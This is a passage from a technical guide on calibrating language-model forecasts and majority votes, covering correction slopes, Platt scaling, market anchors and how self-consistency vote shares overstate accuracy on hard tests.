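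Platt scaling gave no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Murphy reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. But a statistical formula, not a language model, produced the DBnomics forecasts, so only the Polymarket result applies to Gemini. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling helped about twice as much when the model did not have the crowd's forecast as when it did.

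## The case for estimating the correction from outcomes

Published slopes for language-model forecasts range from about 0.4 to 2.27, so no single slope suits all language models. The right slope seems to depend on the model, its evidence and the questions. On this view, a user should estimate the correction from the outcomes of similar questions, and leave the average unchanged if too few of those questions have resolved.

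### A test of √3 on newer questions

Yuan and colleagues retested the fixed slope of √3. Alur, a joint first author, had earlier recommended that slope for the AIA Forecaster. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and told it that its score would penalize overconfidence. The test used ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, with 243 from prediction markets and 1,344 from data sets. The two groups count equally in the scores.

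| Method | Brier score | Change from a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.1517 | |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.57% |
| Slope √3 | 0.1542 | +1.68% |
| Shrinking toward the mean of related questions | 0.1503 | −0.88% |
| The same shrinkage on the log-odds scale | 0.1552 | +2.31% |
| Shrinking toward 0 | 0.1498 | −1.21% |

The paper is inconsistent about which forecasts received the slope of √3. Its formula uses a single run, but a passage in the appendix mentions an ensemble mean. Judging by the consistency scores, they must have been single runs. Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 about the negation of each event and measured how far the two forecasts were from adding up to 1. For ten-run means, the squared gap averaged 0.011. A slope of √3 multiplies the difference between two probabilities by at most √3, so it could raise that average to at most 0.033. The reported figure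 after extremizing is 0.076, which is too high for ten-run means.

This makes the result weaker evidence against extremizing an average. A single run is noisier than an average, and noise lowers the right slope. The gain from averaging implies that GPT-5.1's runs on the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.105, compared with 0.065 for the AIA Forecaster. If 30% to 50% of the questions resolved Yes, the right slope would be roughly 10% to 20% higher for the ten-run mean than for a single run.

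The test does rule out a very high slope. Because √3 did slightly worse than no correction, the best slope was probably below 1.4 for single runs and below about 1.6 for ten-run means. It could also have been below 1. Yuan and colleagues tested each method for significance only against their own method, so the 1.68% loss may be due to chance.

The shrinkage results are no better as a guide to correcting an average. James–Stein shrinkage moves each forecast toward a common value, and moves it further when repeated runs disagree more. Here that value was the mean forecast for a cluster of about seven related questions. Each cluster includes the original question and its negation, whose probabilities average 50%, so the cluster's mean carries little information about how likely the event is. The method also needs ten runs per question to measure their disagreement, but then corrects only the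 first run. Averaging the ten runs helps far more.

### Why the published slopes disagree

The table lists five sets of forecasts by their Brier score before correction. The GPT-5.1 slope is the rough bound given above, and the Claude slope comes from the fit to Nel's data.

| Forecasts | Evidence | Brier score | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ten agents (AIA Forecaster) | Live search | 0.114 | 2.27 |
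| GPT-5.1, single run | Live search | 0.152 | Below about 1.4 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (InfoDelphi), Polymarket | Fixed documents | 0.165 | 0.56 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (InfoDelphi), FutureX | Fixed documents | 0.221 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Kalshi | No news | 0.227 | 0.48 |

Forecasts with better scores generally have higher slopes. Skill is one likely reason, since Li and colleagues' weakest method gained the most from shrinking.

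Brier scores also depend on question difficulty, which affects the slope separately. About 99% of the swimming records in ForecastBench remain unbroken, so a forecaster who always says 0.97 needs a slope of 1.3. Share prices rise in about 58% of cases, so a forecaster who always says 0.62 needs a slope of 0.66. The same forecaster could be slightly too cautious about records and too bold about shares. The AIA Forecaster's high slope is probably due in large part to its questions, since superforecasters also needed a high slope on them.

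The anchor could make a single fault produce slopes both above and below 1, but this explanation does not fit the published studies. Suppose a model overestimates every event by the same amount in log odds, so that 30% of events happen when it forecasts 0.40 and 60% happen when it forecasts 0.70. With an intercept, the fitted slope is 1. Without an intercept, forecasts of 0.40 need a slope of 2.1 and forecasts of 0.70 need a slope of 0.48, which are close to the published extremes. But extremizing helped the AIA Forecaster most between 0.6 and 0.8, where this fault would have made extremizing harmful, and the published slopes below 1 come from fits that included an intercept.

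The models may differ, but o3 was close to calibrated in two other studies, so it does not hedge everywhere. Live search alone does not explain a high slope either, since GPT-5.1 also searched. Search may matter indirectly, by giving a model better evidence that makes its forecasts more accurate.

Leaked outcomes can also raise a slope. The share of search results that leak outcomes understates this risk, because an agent reads many results per question. Murphy had a second model audit the search results that passed a date filter. It flagged 1.5% of the results, but the flagged results were spread over 14 (18%) of the 76 questions that used web search. Some flags were mistaken, and the audit did not measure whether the flagged results changed any forecasts.

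Suppose a calibrated model says 0.70 on 100 questions, and leaks lead it to say 0.70 on another 22 events that all happen. Leaks then affect 18% of the 122 forecasts, 75% of all the events happen, and the right slope is 1.3. Leaks would have to affect more than a third of the forecasts to raise the slope to √3. Leakage could therefore explain part of the AIA Forecaster's slope, but probably not most of it.

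Skill and question difficulty explain the pattern best, although several things varied at once across these studies. Running gpt-5.4-mini on the AIA Forecaster's questions, or the o3 agents on Li and colleagues' questions, would help separate the effect of the system from the effect of the questions.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

The correction can be fitted with an ordinary logistic regression. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the only predictor is the log odds of the aggregate, and the regression returns the slope and intercept. Murphy fits them by minimizing log loss, the average of −ln(p) for events that happen and −ln(1 − p) for those that don't, where p is the corrected probability.

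Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, so one forecast of 0.9999 on an event that does not happen can lower the slope. Murphy's agents can only submit forecasts from 0.02 to 0.98, which limits this problem. If a model sometimes answers exactly 0 or 1, the user has to set such limits before fitting, because the log odds are infinite at those values.

The fit should use the same kind of aggregate that the user will later correct, because the right slope depends on the number of runs and the type of average.

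Different kinds of questions may need different corrections. Murphy therefore adds an offset for each of ForecastBench's nine sources:

new log odds = slope × old log odds + intercept + source offset

A penalty on the squared offsets keeps them small unless the outcomes clearly support them. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, Murphy measured gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Without the crowd's forecast in the prompt, a common slope and intercept gained 1.48 points, and adding the offsets raised the gain to 1.80. With the crowd's forecast, the gains were 0.72 points without the offsets and 0.98 with them. For a system with a Brier score of 0.090, a gain of 1.80 points would lower the score to about 0.080. Murphy found no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

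Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, also let the slope vary by source when they used Platt scaling to correct forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. They fit one slope and intercept to all resolved questions and another pair to each source, then combined the two, giving the source's own values a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions. The same procedure would work equally well for averages of model samples.

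Partial pooling combines a source's slope with the overall slope, which keeps a source with few outcomes from getting an extreme correction by chance. For example, if the overall slope is 0.8 and one source's slope is 1.4, the combined slope is 1.1 with 50 resolved questions from that source and 1.28 with 200. Tiwari and colleagues leave the forecasts unchanged if fewer than 150 questions have resolved overall.

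### Testing the fitted correction

A correction should be tested on questions that were not used to fit it. This is easy to get wrong when one question has several outcomes. In Murphy's data, 200 data-set questions produced 591 outcomes because each question covers several dates. Murphy tested the calibration by leaving out one record at a time, so the fit could include a 30-day forecast of a share price while the test was the 7-day forecast for the same share. The two outcomes are often the same, so Murphy warns that the results may be optimistic. Holding out all of a question's records together avoids the problem.

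Tiwari and colleagues replayed their questions by date and used an outcome for fitting only after it would have become known. This reproduces what a user could have done at the time and tests whether a correction fitted to old questions still works on newer ones. For the AIA Forecaster, a slope fitted on an older benchmark did worse than the fixed √3.

The user should then compare the corrected and uncorrected forecasts question by question. In Murphy's comparison of 12 versions of a forecasting system, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between versions accounted for only 2.7%. Comparing average scores from two different sets of questions would mostly measure which set was easier.

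Small corrections are hard to confirm, but they matter little. With forecasts as spread out as in the earlier example, the standard error of a slope is about 0.22 with 150 questions, 0.17 with 250 and 0.09 with 1,000. If the right slope is 1.2, leaving a forecast of 0.70 uncorrected raises its expected Brier score by 0.001. If the right slope is √3, the score rises by 0.013. A user with a few hundred outcomes can detect most errors large enough to be worth correcting.

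The correction needs a new fit when the model or prompt changes. Murphy's agents write a structured summary of their evidence and current probability after every step. Adding this summary lowered the typical standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on market questions from 0.094 to 0.030, but slightly raised GPT-5.4's. A slope fitted to Gemini's runs without the summary would probably be too low for its runs with the summary.

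The wording of questions also matters. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 whether each event would fail to happen, its Brier score was 0.176, worse than the 0.152 it got with the original wording. The events were the same, and the Brier score treats Yes and No alike.

### What fitted weights show for different models

Researchers who combine different models often fit a weight for each. If the combined log odds are a weighted sum of the models' log odds, the total of the weights works like a correction slope. Two weights of 0.5 total 1, which gives the plain mean of the log odds. The theory of separate evidence suggests a total above 1, because different models may draw on different evidence.

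Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, fitted such weights to pairs of models on ForecastBench to find out whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They chose the weights that minimized the Brier score on half the questions and tested them on the other half. In nine groups of models with at least 4,000 questions in common, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.65 and 0.85. With the weights from one group, 0.34 and 0.51, two forecasts of 0.70 combine to 0.67.

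So even for different models, overconfidence mattered more than separate evidence. Peng and colleagues selected these pairs by their test scores, and most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may have different totals. But their results for fixed rules support the same conclusion. The plain mean of log odds beat both members in 52% of the 97 pairs in these groups. A rule with weights of 0.56 each, equivalent to a slope of 1.12, did so in 41%. The fitted weights did so in every pair, partly because they could also favor the better model.

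Weighting the probabilities directly worked even better. Across all 1,121 pairs in the main experiment, it matched or beat the strongest model in the group 28% of the time, compared with 7% for weighted log odds. The weights of the best pairs again added up to less than 1, between 0.66 and 0.79 in the nine large groups. On the probability scale, a total below 1 pulls every forecast toward 0% instead of 50%. With a total of 0.79, two forecasts of 0.70 combine to 0.55, and two forecasts of 0.20 combine to 0.16.

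The questions probably explain much of this advantage. More than 60% of the questions in the full data set ask about combinations of two events, such as rain in one city but not in another. Only one of the four possible combinations can happen, so most of these questions resolve No. The weighted log odds had no intercept, so they could not lower all the forecasts. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that their forecasts were also too high, but by less. Their shrinkage toward 0 multiplied every forecast by about 0.95, which improved the score by 1.21%.

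Peng and colleagues also tested whether recalibration alone could explain the gains by applying Platt scaling to each weaker model separately and comparing the best recalibrated model with the best pair. They conclude that recalibration does not generally explain the gains, so the second model must often contribute something that adjusting a slope and intercept cannot. A second sample from the same model would usually contribute much less.

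Fitted methods can use more than the average. Igor Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), as described by Peng and colleagues, combined forecasts from fifteen models. Logistic regression and neural networks trained on outcomes beat both the individual models and the standard averages. Douven then searched for simple formulas that reproduced the results and found that disagreement among the models was an important source of the gain. Disagreement may be less useful for repeated runs of one model. Murphy's shrinkage rule depends on the spread among runs, and the best setting in cross-validation was no shrinkage.

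The written reasoning may help more than the spread of the forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on earlier outcomes to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. When it read ten runs on the same question, it improved the Brier score by 8.88%, compared with 6.57% for the plain mean. A version that read the reasoning on related questions improved the score by 9.32%, but by only 2.67% when it was given the forecasts without the reasoning. The difference between the 9.32% improvement and the plain mean's 6.57% was not statistically significant.

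### Using a market price as the anchor

For some questions, a prediction market or a crowd has already made a forecast. This can be a better anchor than 50% or the base rate, because it concerns the particular event. Tiwari and colleagues combine the two forecasts as

combined forecast = market forecast + λ × (model forecast − market forecast)

where they fit λ to past outcomes. A λ of 1 uses the model's forecast alone, and a λ of 0 uses the market's.

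The test used 4,974 questions and four open models that answered without searching. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, much worse than the 0.0757 of the recalibrated market, crowd and statistical forecasts. Combining all the forecasts still lowered the score to 0.0732. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was 0.0023, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the improvement is uncertain.

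The models' forecasts received little weight on questions where many people took part. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, λ averaged 0.20, and in the quarter with the most it averaged 0.03. If the market probability is 0.70 and the model's is 0.55, the combined forecast is 0.67 with the first weight and almost 0.70 with the second. A stronger model with access to news might receive more weight.

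When the model was shown the market's forecast first, its answers moved closer to the market's, so the possible gain in Brier score from combining the two fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A user who plans to combine the forecasts should therefore ask the model without showing it the market's forecast.

### When no outcomes are available

Without outcome data, the best default is to average the samples and apply no slope. Suppose the average is 0.70 and the user thinks it equally likely that 81% or 62% of such events happen. Leaving the forecast at 0.70 adds 0.009 to the expected Brier score, compared with knowing the right frequency. Either raising it to 0.81 or lowering it to 0.62 adds 0.018. A correction is worthwhile only if the user has a good reason to think the average is more likely to be too moderate than too extreme, or the reverse.

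A user with no record of the model's performance may still know the base rate, meaning how often similar questions resolved Yes in the past. Comparing it with the model's average forecast can reveal whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, which is a common fault. If the base rate is 30% and the model's forecasts average 0.45, they are probably too high. Subtracting about 0.65 from their log odds would lower 0.70 to 0.55 and 0.20 to 0.12. This corrects only the intercept, and it assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones.

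Another check is to ask about the opposite event. If a model gives 0.60 to a bill passing and 0.55 to it not passing, it overestimates whichever outcome the question describes. Averaging 0.60 with 1 − 0.55 gives 0.525. In Yuan and colleagues' data, averaging ten runs reduced the squared gap between such pairs from 0.047 to 0.011. More samples would not remove the gap, since extrapolating to unlimited runs leaves about 0.007, a typical gap of eight or nine percentage points. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as a model that hedges may give 0.55 and 0.45 when the evidence warrants 0.80 and 0.20.

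Yuan and colleagues tested a broader version of this check. They took one forecast on each question in a related cluster and changed the forecasts as little as possible to make them obey the rules of probability. This adjustment used no outcomes and improved the Brier score by 2.79%. But it needs about seven runs, and ten runs on the original question improved the score by more than twice as much.

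Capping extreme forecasts, as many of the winning Metaculus bots did, is a precaution with little downside. Under a logarithmic score, lowering a forecast from 0.994 to 0.98 worsens the score by 0.014 if the event happens and improves it by 1.2 if it does not. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 1.2% of such forecasts are wrong.

A user can also prepare for a later fit by saving the probability from every run, along with the model version, the prompt and the source of the question. Once a few hundred questions have resolved, the user can fit a slope to these records for single runs and for averages of any number of runs.

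## Votes among sampled answers

Self-consistency takes the most common answer among a model's samples. That answer's vote share does not measure the chance that it is right, and on hard questions the share is usually much higher than that chance. Many systems still use the share as an estimate of that chance, for instance to decide whether to accept the answer or pass the question to a stronger model.

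### What a vote share estimates

In each run, the model writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. A program extracts the answers and counts matching ones as votes for the same answer. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, dropped any without a readable answer, and broke ties alphabetically. Some systems weight votes by the model's confidence, but here every vote counts equally.

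Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyzes such a count for a yes-or-no question. If the model answers Yes with probability p, and k of n independent samples are Yes, then k/n estimates p. This estimate doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, Sydney's vote share is 100% no matter how many samples are taken.

The winner's share of the votes also slightly overestimates how often the model gives that answer, because the user picks the winner after counting. If a model is equally likely to answer Yes or No, the winning answer gets 62% of ten votes on average. Nowak proves that this bias is at most 1/√(2πn), which is about 13 percentage points for ten votes and 4 for a hundred.

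### More votes favor the model's usual answer

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) defines a question's vote margin as the probability that a sample gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong answer. With enough samples, the correct answer is almost certain to win the vote if the margin is positive and almost certain to lose if it is negative.

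Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The more common answer wins 68% of the time with 5 votes, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. With 101 votes, voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 98% if that answer is correct, but lowers it from 40% to 2% if that answer is wrong. The winner's share of the votes settles at about 60% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the winning answer is correct.

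The margin also determines how quickly this happens. Li and Long show that when the model favors the correct answer, the chance that it fails to win is at most

(m − 1) × e^(−bs), where s = −ln(1 − (√u − √v)²)

Here b is the number of votes, m is the number of possible answers, u is the probability of the correct answer and v is the probability of the most likely wrong answer. Halving this bound takes about 34 more votes when u is 0.60 and v is 0.40, but only about three when u is 0.80 and v is 0.20. A similar bound, without the factor m − 1, limits the correct answer's chance of winning when a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one.

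Negative margins are common on hard tests. Li and Long took nine samples on each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer outvoted the correct one on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. A limit of 1,024 tokens per sample probably raised these rates by cutting off long solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, gpt-4.1-mini's voted answers were wrong only about 4% of the time.

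Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting among 64 sampled answers instead of using one raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama 3 8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger than the losses. On some questions, voting raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 65 percentage points.

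### Treating votes as independent evidence

Treating each vote as independent evidence would make a vote share much more extreme. Suppose a question has two options, a model's samples are right 60% of the time, and eight of ten votes go to one answer. Each vote would add ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, to the log odds of the answer it supports. The two opposing votes would cancel two of the eight, and the remaining six would give log odds of 2.43. That is a probability of 0.92, compared with a vote share of 0.8.

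The vote share is 0.80, so pooling the votes this way has the same effect as applying a slope of 1.75. This is close to √3 only because there happen to be ten votes. For a fixed vote share, the implied slope is proportional to the number of votes. With 80 votes out of 100, the slope is 17.5, and the calculated chance that the winner is wrong is about 1 in 37 billion.

The error is to treat 60%, an average over many questions, as the accuracy on this one. All ten samples face the same question, so they share its difficulty and its misleading features. Suppose two thirds of the questions are easy and the rest are misleading, and the model answers each easy question correctly 80% of the time and each misleading one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 60%. An eight-to-two split is equally likely on either kind of question, but the winning answer is right on the easy ones and wrong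 on the misleading ones. An answer with eight of ten votes is therefore right only two thirds of the time.

The table compares these figures for three vote counts. The last column assumes the mixture of easy and misleading questions.

| Votes for the winner | Pooled as independent evidence | Vote share | One vote added per option | Mixture of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
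| 8 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 80 of 100 | Above 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A user can check the independence assumption without knowing any correct answers, by looking at how much vote shares vary across questions. If the model were right 60% of the time on every question, almost all shares based on 100 votes would fall between 50% and 70%, and a share of 80% would be very rare. Shares that vary more widely than this show that the questions differ, but not which ones the model gets wrong.

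Treating the ten votes as fewer independent samples would make the pooled figure less extreme, but the right figure also depends on how often the model favors a wrong answer.

### What smoothing can correct

Smoothing, the rule used in the earlier loan default example, adds one imaginary vote to each option before calculating the share. Eight of ten votes become nine of twelve, or 0.75. The result is the probability that the next sample will match the winner, if every underlying share from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start.

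Smoothing adds one imaginary vote for each option, which shrinks vote shares toward an even split, but less so as real votes accumulate. On a two-option question, it lowers a unanimous share to 0.80 with three votes, 0.92 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. This suits the uncertainty that comes from having few samples. With four options, the share is pulled toward 25%, so eight of ten votes become 9/14, or 0.64. For open-ended questions, the user has to decide how many possible answers to allow for.

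A user who plans to apply a correction slope needs some smoothing anyway, because a unanimous vote has infinite log odds.

Smoothing barely corrects for errors that the samples have in common. If all 50 votes on a four-option question agree, it lowers the winning answer's share only from 1 to 0.94, but unanimous answers can be wrong far more than 6% of the time.

### An audit of agreement and accuracy

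The largest direct test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026), analyzed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course had collected the samples, drawing 50 per question at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

On GPQA, the winning answers of gpt-4.1, the largest of the three models, had an average vote share of 0.89 but were right only 48% of the time. The calibration error (the average gap between vote share and accuracy) was 0.41. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the winning answer was wrong in almost half of those cases. Used as the probability that the winning answer was right, the vote share had a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.48.

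Mean agreement exceeded the accuracy of the winning answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, so none of them was underconfident on average. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better than gpt-4.1 on GPQA, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that prompt, its mean agreement was 0.79, its accuracy was 58% and its calibration error was 0.22.

The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. The winning answer was right 48% of the time for both models, but mean agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini. A smaller check on newer models gave a similar result. With ten samples per question on the same 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94 and an accuracy of 58%.

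Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on their content. When Ding changed the order, the same answer won the vote on only 56% of questions for gpt-4.1 and 35% for gpt-4.1-mini. A user can shuffle the options between samples so that a preference for a position isn't mistaken for agreement about the answer. Ding also found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, so the true error rates may be slightly lower than reported.

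Bahuguna's two models show the same problem. When the winning answer had at least 75% of the votes, it was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. This was Llama's least accurate group, below the 30.4% for winners with between 25% and 50% of the votes. Only 35 of Llama's questions reached 75% agreement, so the order could be due to chance, but there is no sign that agreement among Llama's answers predicted accuracy on this test.

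### Why wrong answers win so often

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's records to test the independence assumption directly. They calculated how often a wrong answer would win if every question had the model's average accuracy and wrong votes were spread evenly over the other options. The predicted rate was at most 0.6% in three of the four GPQA settings and 8.8% in the fourth. The observed rates ranged from 42% to 60%.

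Giving each question its own accuracy raised the predictions to between 29% and 46%. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore explain most of the cases where a wrong answer won the vote. The remaining gap is what one would expect if wrong votes cluster on particular options instead of spreading evenly.

Zhang and colleagues then used other sets of 50 samples to estimate which wrong answers the model preferred on each question, and simulated independent votes from those preferences. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of their index of agreement among samples when the winning answer was wrong. When they repeated this with a fixed prompt on five open models and two tests, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement in all ten combinations. Samples can therefore be independent and still agree on a wrong answer, because they all come from the same skewed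 distribution. This fits Bay and Yearick's finding that attempts at a single problem were almost uncorrelated.

The distribution also depends on the prompt. For gpt-4.1-mini, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample votes on the same GPQA question, usually from different students. The winners differed in 40% of all pairs, and in 17% of pairs where at least 98% of the samples in one of the votes agreed. A share of 0.98 may therefore apply only to one wording of the question, and spreading the samples over several wordings would probably lower it.

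Training and settings can make wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from each of eight model configurations, for a total of 74,944 samples. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing the model.

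Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (both models on five tests). For Qwen3-8B, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The models fail on different problems with reasoning on than with it off, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems answered wrongly at least twice in each mode. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

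Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the proportion of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model gives fewer wrong answers, but each wrong answer is more likely to get a large share of the votes. Agreement became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ranked by agreement, Qwen3-8B's right answers on MATH-500 came above its wrong ones 92% of the time with reasoning and 95% without.

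Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, measured the same concentration of errors on mathematics problems, using 200 samples per problem. When a wrong answer won on the MATH problems, it accounted for 65% to 87% of all wrong samples, depending on the model. On AIME the range was 20% to 63%. In a separate test on yes-or-no questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes samples more random, changed the winner in only 2.9% of cases.

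That test compared the accuracy of votes among 25 samples with the average accuracy of single samples, for five open models. On 100 factual questions, voting changed accuracy by −0.1 to +5.9 percentage points. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the change was −3.1 to +1.6 points. These question sets are too small to rule out modest gains.

The models' winning answers on the exam questions were right only 9% to 29% of the time, below the 50% that a coin flip would score. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models failed, which helps explain the low scores. On a set like this, even shrinking a winning answer's vote share to 50% would overstate its chance of being right.

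Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the least favorable case for voting, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favorable. All the wrong votes go to the same answer, so the correct answer needs a majority. On an open-ended question, a correct answer can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several answers.

### Where vote shares match accuracy

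Scattered errors help explain why vote shares work better on some tests. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) proposes a way to find the most common answer by comparing the model's internal representations of its responses. With ten samples per question, plain vote shares had a calibration error of 0.076 on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, and 0.044 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The proposed method had errors of 0.140 and 0.052, so vote shares were better calibrated on both sets.

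Voting also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 39.4% to 52.5% on MATH and from 62.4% to 72.7% on TriviaQA. These gains came from counting votes alone, without a verifier to filter out wrong answers. Verifiers therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the success of aggregation in mathematics, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to them.

A calibration error has no sign, so it does not show whether the vote shares were too high or too low, but other figures in the paper do. Oh and Lee report how often a randomly chosen sample matched the most common answer. This rate equals the winner's mean vote share, except that ties may raise it slightly. The table compares this share with the winner's accuracy for some of their models and some of Ding's. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, mostly easier than those in GPQA.

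| Model and test | Source | Mean vote share | Winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Oh and Lee | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | Oh and Lee | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Oh and Lee | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | Oh and Lee | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Oh and Lee | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Oh and Lee | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step prompt, GPQA | Ding | 0.79 | 0.58 |
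| gpt-4.1, AIME | Ding | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | Ding | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA | Ding | 0.89 | 0.48 |

In the top row, the vote share is underconfident by about eight percentage points. Ties cannot explain this, because they would make the share look too high. Oh and Lee ran four tests of this kind on three models, and this is the only one of the twelve combinations in which accuracy exceeded the mean share. In three others, the share was too high by about two points or less.

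The table also suggests that the calibration error of 0.076 on MATH does not hold for every model. A calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean share and mean accuracy, and on MATH that gap is 0.08 for Qwen3-8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.15 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The leading answer's vote share underestimates its chance of being correct when the correct votes all go to one answer and the wrong votes are split among several. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough votes, the correct answer gets the most, but its share stays near 40%. On school-level arithmetic, a weak model may often make different mistakes in different samples and still reach the correct answer more often than any other.

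Difficulty seems to affect the gap between vote share and accuracy more than answer format does. On AIME, where answers are open-ended, gpt-4.1's errors were scattered enough to keep its mean share at 0.46, but its winning answers were right only 17% of the time. MMLU and GPQA both offer four options, yet shares were much closer to accuracy on MMLU than on GPQA. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to be plausible, so wrong votes can easily concentrate on one of them.

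A more capable model does not necessarily have better-calibrated vote shares. On MATH, Llama 3.3 70B was 16 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, but its mean vote share was 20 points higher.

### Choosing the direction of the correction

The winning answer's vote share should be made less extreme when the model often favors wrong answers, as on GPQA and AIME. It needs no adjustment when the average share is close to the winning answer's accuracy, as for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. It should be made more extreme when accuracy is higher than the average share, as for the same model on GSM8K. Users can't tell from agreement alone which case applies, so they need some questions with known answers.

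A few hundred questions are enough to find a large error. With 250, the standard error of the winning answer's accuracy is about three percentage points, while the gaps on GPQA were 20 points or more. The user can then smooth the vote shares and fit a slope and intercept, as for averaged forecasts, keeping the number of votes the same in later use.

The slope may have to be very low. Zhang and colleagues report that GPQA answers that won all 50 votes were right 59% of the time for gpt-4.1, 74% for gpt-4.1-mini, and 83% for gpt-4.1-mini with a step-by-step prompt. Smoothing lowers the vote share of these answers from 1 to 0.94. With an anchor of 50%, lowering 0.94 further to the observed accuracies takes slopes of 0.13, 0.37 and 0.56.

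Without known answers to check against, the evidence favors lowering the vote share rather than raising it, because the published errors in vote shares are mostly overestimates. Smoothing is a safe start, and on difficult questions the user should treat even a unanimous vote as weak evidence. For averaged forecasts, by contrast, the best default was to apply no slope.

Agreement is more reliable as a guide to when to stop sampling, because that decision depends only on whether more votes would change the winner. In a simulation on existing samples, Ding stopped each vote once a consensus had formed. This took about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the winning answers were no less accurate.

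## Averages of stated confidence in an answer

When a user asks for a stated confidence with each answer, the samples show both how often an answer appears and how confident the model says it is in that answer. Different ways of combining the two can produce very different probabilities from the same samples, even before any correction.

### Combining five samples

Suppose four samples each answer A with a confidence of 0.9, and a fifth answers B with a confidence of 0.8. Every method below chooses A.

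- The winner's mean confidence averages only the samples that gave the winning answer, which makes 0.90.
- The weighted vote share divides the total confidence behind A by the total behind all answers. This is 3.6 / 4.4, or 0.82.
- The all-sample average divides the total confidence behind A by the number of samples, so the sample that answered B counts as zero. This is 3.6 / 5, or 0.72.

The table adds two other splits, with the same confidence of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B.

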